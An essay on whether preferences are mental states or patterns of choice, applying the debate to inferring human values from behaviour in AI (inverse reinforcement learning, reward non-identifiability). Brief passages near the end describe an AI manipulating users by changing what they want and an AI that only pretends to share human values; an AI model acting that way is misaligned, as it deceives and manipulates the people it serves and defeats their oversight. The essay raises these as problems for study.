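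The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that a realistic model needs finely described alternatives, because politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit. He reads Dietrich and List as splitting such alternatives into a coarse option and a context. On this reading, the two approaches are closer than List suggests. But the split helps to predict choices in new situations. Someone who attributes the guest's choice to politeness can predict what he will do with cake or the last comfortable chair, which someone with only a ranking of apples-in-context can't do.

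### Beliefs and the two diners

So far, the agents have known what they were choosing. Samuelson's original theory made the same assumption, which Guala regards as its main limitation. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent have opposite preferences over restaurants but go to the same one, because Tony believes that his favourite is closed.

More observations don't necessarily help us choose between explanations, as Franz's trip to Starbucks shows. He values coffee at 10 units of utility and gives Starbucks a 90 per cent chance of having some and the office 10 per cent, so he will go if the walk reduces his utility by less than (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8 units. Now take a colleague who values coffee at 40 but gives Starbucks only a 30 per cent chance. She also gives the office 10 per cent, so she will go if the walk reduces her utility by less than (0.3 − 0.1) × 40 = 8 units. If Starbucks moved farther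 away, they would both stop going at the same point, even though she wants coffee much more than he does and is much less confident of finding it there.

A behaviourist could distinguish them by offering to sell each a cup already on the desk, since the colleague would pay more. But this test works only if both believe the cup contains coffee, which raises Guala's circularity problem about beliefs and preferences again.

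Guala adds a case in which the difference affects how economists should model a situation. Tony gives nothing towards a Christmas fair because he thinks nobody else will, and he is sorry it won't happen. Vincent gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. Beck points out that Tony may be facing a coordination problem, in which he would contribute if he expected others to, whereas Vincent is not. Tony's regret is evidence of this before anybody's contribution has changed. A behaviourist could find this out by waiting to see whether Tony gives when his neighbours do, but she can't obviously explain why his regret was already relevant.

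### Thoma's limited mentalism

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that the theory can survive such cases if its defenders accept a "limited mentalism" about the options. On this view, economists need to know what an agent believes to describe what she is choosing between, but they can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices.

Beck quotes Thoma's two conditions for describing options. First, the description must be consistent with the agent's beliefs about her actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, if Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream, economists should describe her as choosing avocado cream, and they will then not expect her to order wasabi next time. Second, the description must include any feature whose perceived presence or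 absence would change her choice.

Thoma's proposal also deals with the dinner guest. Whether an apple is the largest affects his choice, so it belongs in the description of the apple, and an ordering of the apples described this way will fit what he does. An economist can stop there and leave psychologists to find out whether he wants to be polite or to be admired. Thoma considers this an advantage because it keeps economics separate from psychology, avoids doubtful claims about mental processes, and lets economists apply the same theory to agents who make decisions in different ways.

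Beck replies that functionalism has these advantages too, since it also leaves open how a preference works inside the agent. His main objection is to Thoma's condition that descriptions of options include whatever would change the agent's choice. The obvious reason a feature would change the choice is that the agent's preferences or motives respond to it. Other philosophers already propose describing options by the features that an agent's preferences track. Beck argues that if Thoma's condition selects exactly the same features, her account only restates their proposal and still relies on information about motives.

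This objection seems too strong. A gardener can discover that a plant grows towards light without knowing anything about its cells, and an economist can discover that the guest avoids the largest apple without knowing why. Beck is right that motives probably explain the pattern, but it doesn't follow that the economist must know those motives to describe it.

The concession about beliefs is a bigger problem for behaviourism. Guala objects that a behaviourist who relies on beliefs is using the kind of psychological concept she wanted to eliminate. Hausman adds that Tony and Vincent, who walk into the same restaurant, no longer count as making the same choice, and that nobody can tell from watching them what each of them chose. Thoma's position combines mentalism about beliefs with behaviourism about preferences, and it differs from the ontological thesis that Dietrich and List attack.

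### Coffee, tea and the right level of detail

Thoma also argues directly against treating economists' preferences as mental states. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers its taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her consistent preferences, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and likewise for tea. But the desires that explain her behaviour are simpler: she likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm. She need not think about meetings on a quiet day, so Thoma sees no reason to believe that the drinker mentally ranks all these detailed options.

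Beck answers that a functionalist doesn't need such a conscious ranking. The preference can be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if parts of it are inactive on a particular day. Economists who observed her only on quiet days and concluded that she always prefers coffee would be wrong about this mechanism. But a behaviourist could equally say they were wrong about what she would choose.

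Hausman understands a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the agent considers relevant. He accepts that nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of this kind, and treats it as an idealization. If only meetings affect whether an agent drinks coffee or tea, economists can mention meetings and ignore everything else. He also points out that observed choices are no more detailed than desires. Someone who has recorded the agent's drinks for weeks may still be surprised when the agent has a sore throat and asks for tea.

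In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) agrees that such idealizations are often justified. She objects that the level of detail at which preferences fit someone's choices may not be the level at which her mental states explain them. Economists who insist on a mentalistic interpretation may then have to sacrifice either fitting the choices or explaining them. Thoma would rather they first choose whatever descriptions fit the choices, then ask which mental states best explain the pattern. She expects these will usually be attitudes to particular aspects of an option rather than overall rankings of options.

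Dietrich and List could accept much of this. In a reasons structure, an agent's preference for coffee over tea on a given morning results from what matters to her then and how she ranks the relevant properties, such as tasting of coffee or keeping her calm. These properties are close to the coarse desires Thoma has in mind. But the agent still has to rank whole bundles of properties, such as being calm without the taste of coffee against having the taste without being calm. Thoma's doubt about whether people have such overall rankings applies here too.

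## Inferring human values from behaviour in AI

Dietrich and List do not discuss artificial intelligence in their 2016 paper, and a search found no work applying it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. But their distinctions are useful there, because many alignment researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching their behaviour. These researchers have to decide whether the values they infer are more than a summary of that behaviour.

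### Rewards and decision procedures

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state of the environment. The system then learns a policy, or rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's policy and looks for the reward she is pursuing.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference theory. They also explain why copying people's behaviour is not enough. To predict how a new tax on trades would affect investors, for example, an economist needs to know what the investors want from trading, because their past behaviour comes from a market without the tax.

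But people's behaviour depends on how they make decisions as well as on what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits her observed policy π if p(R) = π. If a woman picks A over B, at least three kinds of pair fit her choice.

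| Her decision procedure | Reward for A | Reward for B | What an AI should give her to maximize her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| Picks A by habit | Any number | Any number | Depends on the numbers |

Watching her choose another thousand times won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that she will pick A every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew what a person would do in every state, every reward function would still fit. The proof is trivial, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

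Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. Suppose rewards can be anything from −1 to 1. If A is really worth −1 to the woman and B is worth 1, an AI that gives her A loses 2 units compared with giving her B. The AI can limit its expected loss to 1 in the worst case by tossing a coin, but it can't do better than that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

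### Why simplicity does not select the sensible explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor does not rule out the hypothesis that the woman minimizes her reward, silly as it may seem. They measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the minimizer is about as simple as the maximizer. Given a program for any pair, a programmer can put one minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward. This makes the program hardly any longer, and the behaviour stays the same because the two signs cancel out.

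Some absurd pairs are even among the simplest that fit. If a pair fits a person, running its planner on its reward gives her policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into a new pair, whose reward is 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for everything else, and whose planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This new pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits, and it describes her as wanting to do exactly what she does and never making a mistake.

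These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible pair, which matches our own judgements about when people are irrational, is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. Their main reason is that a sensible pair must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the minus signs are enough to cause trouble, because an AI that got the sign wrong would work against the person in everything.

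This seems to be a problem for Dietrich and List, who use Occam's razor when no evidence favours one explanation over another. But they would first look for more evidence, including what people say. Such evidence is of limited help, because speech is also behaviour and a complete policy already covers it. Brain scans are more promising, since the proofs concern an observer who has only behavioural evidence. A scan might show that the woman never compares A with B, which would favour habit as the explanation.

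Functionalism gives Dietrich and List a better answer to the minimizer. If a preference is whatever motivates someone's actions, then the state that makes the woman pick A is a preference for A, and describing her as minimizing the opposite reward only changes the notation. The principle of charity, which they also accept, counts against the minimizer too. But functionalism and charity are assumptions that an observer brings to the evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need some assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

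Charity is also less useful for identifying particular mistakes. A woman who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may enjoy smoking, or she may be addicted and wish she could stop. Neither explanation makes her wholly unreasonable, so charity gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An AI that assumed this would expect certain kinds of mistake and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If it does, it does so by ruling out the minimizer in advance, which makes it a candidate for the kind of assumption Armstrong and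 Mindermann ask for rather than a refutation of their argument. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

### When behaviour identifies a reward

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids these difficulties by assuming that people maximize their reward, perhaps with random errors. Even then, more than one reward function fits their behaviour. Suppose Franz can walk to the café and, once there, either drink a coffee or leave without one. He may dislike the walk or enjoy it.

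| What Franz does | Reward if he dislikes the walk | Reward if he enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the office | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the café | −2 | 3 |
| Drinks a coffee there | 10 | 5 |
| Leaves without a coffee | 0 | −5 |

Going for a coffee brings him 8 units in either case, and going without drinking one brings him −2, so both reward functions predict the same behaviour. To get from one to the other, we add 5 to the reward for reaching the café and subtract 5 from the reward for anything he does there. In general, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and replace the reward r with

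r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and β says how much the agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. This is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a theorem, which it credits partly to a 2002 paper by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, that behaviour in a single environment identifies rewards only up to such changes, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general environments, where behaviour also leaves open the rewards in situations that the person never gets into.

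Changing the environment can help. Suppose roadworks forced Franz back to the office door every time he set out. He would stay in if he disliked the walk, but might go out anyway if he enjoyed it. Rolland and colleagues work out when a reward function can be recovered, up to a constant, from the behaviour of two people who share it but live in different environments or differ in patience. Each person's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, so with |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. Because both people have the same rewards, these unknowns must satisfy a set of equations. The rewards can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

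Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, observing any number of people is not enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. Using different environments doesn't help distinguish the minimizer from the maximizer, because they behave the same way in all of them.

Another approach is to assume some of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes a method in which the analyst sets the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. If we assume that going without coffee is worth 0 to Franz wherever he is, then he must dislike the walk, but nothing in his behaviour supports that assumption. According to the paper, if people don't make decisions as the model assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one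 they have.

A model that leaves out beliefs can learn the wrong reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model omits something relevant, the learned reward can partly reflect people's beliefs and constraints. If a model left out Tony's belief that Pizza Vesuvio is closed, his choice of the other restaurant would look like a preference for it.

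Some researchers accept a reward function that may differ from the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, looks for a reward that approximately preserves how agents respond to one another. A behaviourist can be content with this, since either reward function is enough to predict what Franz will do on the same streets. A mentalist thinks at most one of them is right about Franz, and can ask him whether he likes the walk.

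Other researchers try to infer more than a reward. *MindZero* (2026) presents a method for inferring a user's beliefs and goals together from her actions, so that an AI can help without being asked. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting human evaluators' feedback by modelling what they believe about an AI's behaviour. For example, if an evaluator approves a program because she wrongly believes that the AI tested it, her approval is evidence that she values tested programs, not that she values this one.

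In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about much more than they can show in their actions, so an AI should infer their values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If it knows that someone values her health, it could infer that she would want a vaccine nobody has yet offered her. If models that make such inferences turn out to explain people best, Dietrich and List's argument would give us a reason to regard the beliefs and goals those models attribute to people as real.

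### Predicting behaviour and inferring mental states

Companies that recommend songs, posts or products rely mostly on what users do. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says the industry has largely stopped using people's ratings because they predict behaviour less well. Gul and Pesendorfer would likewise judge economic theories by how well they predict behaviour.

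Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, think that this is often the wrong test. They imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects how fast they disappear and orders bigger ones. It predicts his eating very well and keeps him supplied with milk, but he now eats far more Doritos than he would like and has mixed feelings about owning it. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state. They compare it to sonar, which gives a submarine's commander only the times at which echoes return. To turn these into distances, he needs to know how sound travels in water. Similarly, more data about eating will improve the pantry's predictions, but the designer can't infer what the owner wants from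 the data without some psychology.

The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg et al. also describe an audit of Facebook that two of them, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, carried out with colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower for users in India, even after the researchers controlled for how interested users were in the posts. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts by friends inside and outside their own group about equally.

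Kleinberg et al. blame automatic behaviour, since people scroll through a feed without much thought. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. This is decent evidence that clicks can misrepresent what people would say they want. Kleinberg et al. admit they have less direct evidence about another example, systems that learn to read X-rays from radiologists' judgements and may copy the mistakes tired radiologists make.

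They suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as commenting, and surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want. Designers could then apply the findings to other users. Search engines already do something similar. Engineers improved their rankings by correcting for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page.

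All this supports Dietrich and List's view that evidence should not be limited to choices, but it supports mentalism less strongly. In a note, Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose "more deliberately and consciously". A behaviourist could accept that definition, since it concerns only choices under different conditions. Franklin et al. are more clearly mentalist, since they define a preference as a mental process, conscious or unconscious, that produces a sense of liking or disliking.

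### Which preferences an AI should serve

Kleinberg et al.'s definition also favours one of the pantry owner's desires over the other. He wants Doritos when he sees them and wants to eat fewer when he thinks about it, and both desires may be real. Somebody has to decide which one the pantry should serve. It isn't obvious that the more thoughtful desire should always take priority, since, as Franklin and colleagues point out, some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

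What a person prefers and which preferences an AI should serve are separate questions. Dietrich and List set normative economics aside, so their argument bears only on what people prefer. If their argument succeeds, an AI can be right or wrong when it infers that its owner wants to eat less, but it doesn't follow that the AI should hide the owner's Doritos.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, would leave more of the decision to the person by using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want on reflection. People could then correct their own mistakes without a policymaker having to assume that the same behaviour is good for everyone.

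Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preferences the target of alignment. They think people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, which is close to Dietrich and List's idea of a reasons structure. Sometimes people can't rank their options, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. An AI with a complete ranking might push her towards one option before she had made up her mind. Preferences also change, and an AI that tried to satisfy whatever its user currently wanted might do so more easily by changing what she wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if we judge AI systems only by whether they satisfy expressed preferences, we can't tell the ones that respect people from the ones that manipulate them.

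Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that learning a reward is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A mentalist can accept this proposal, because it concerns what an AI should do with people's preferences and doesn't deny that they have any. Such an assistant will also often need to know what its user wants.

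Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Samir Okasha agrees with their mentalist interpretation of decision theory when the theory is used to explain choices, but argues that a behaviouristic interpretation is appropriate when it is used to prescribe how people should choose. A behaviouristic interpretation might suit an AI that advises someone on keeping her choices consistent. But an AI that infers someone's values from her behaviour is using decision theory to explain what she does, and Okasha accepts mentalism for that use. His view also leaves open whose preferences an AI should serve, because decision theory covers how an agent should pursue her own preferences, not whether anyone else should help her.

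People may eventually have to ask the same questions about AI systems' own preferences. In February 2016, List told Herfeld that if attributing beliefs and preferences to a future AI system turned out to be the best way to make sense of it, the system "might have a mind", implemented in different hardware from ours. His 2021 article, "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence", compares AI systems with organized groups as non-human agents. *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025), a blog post, gives a practical reason to look beyond behaviour: an AI that only pretends to share our values may behave just like one that does, so researchers would have to examine its internal workings to tell the difference.
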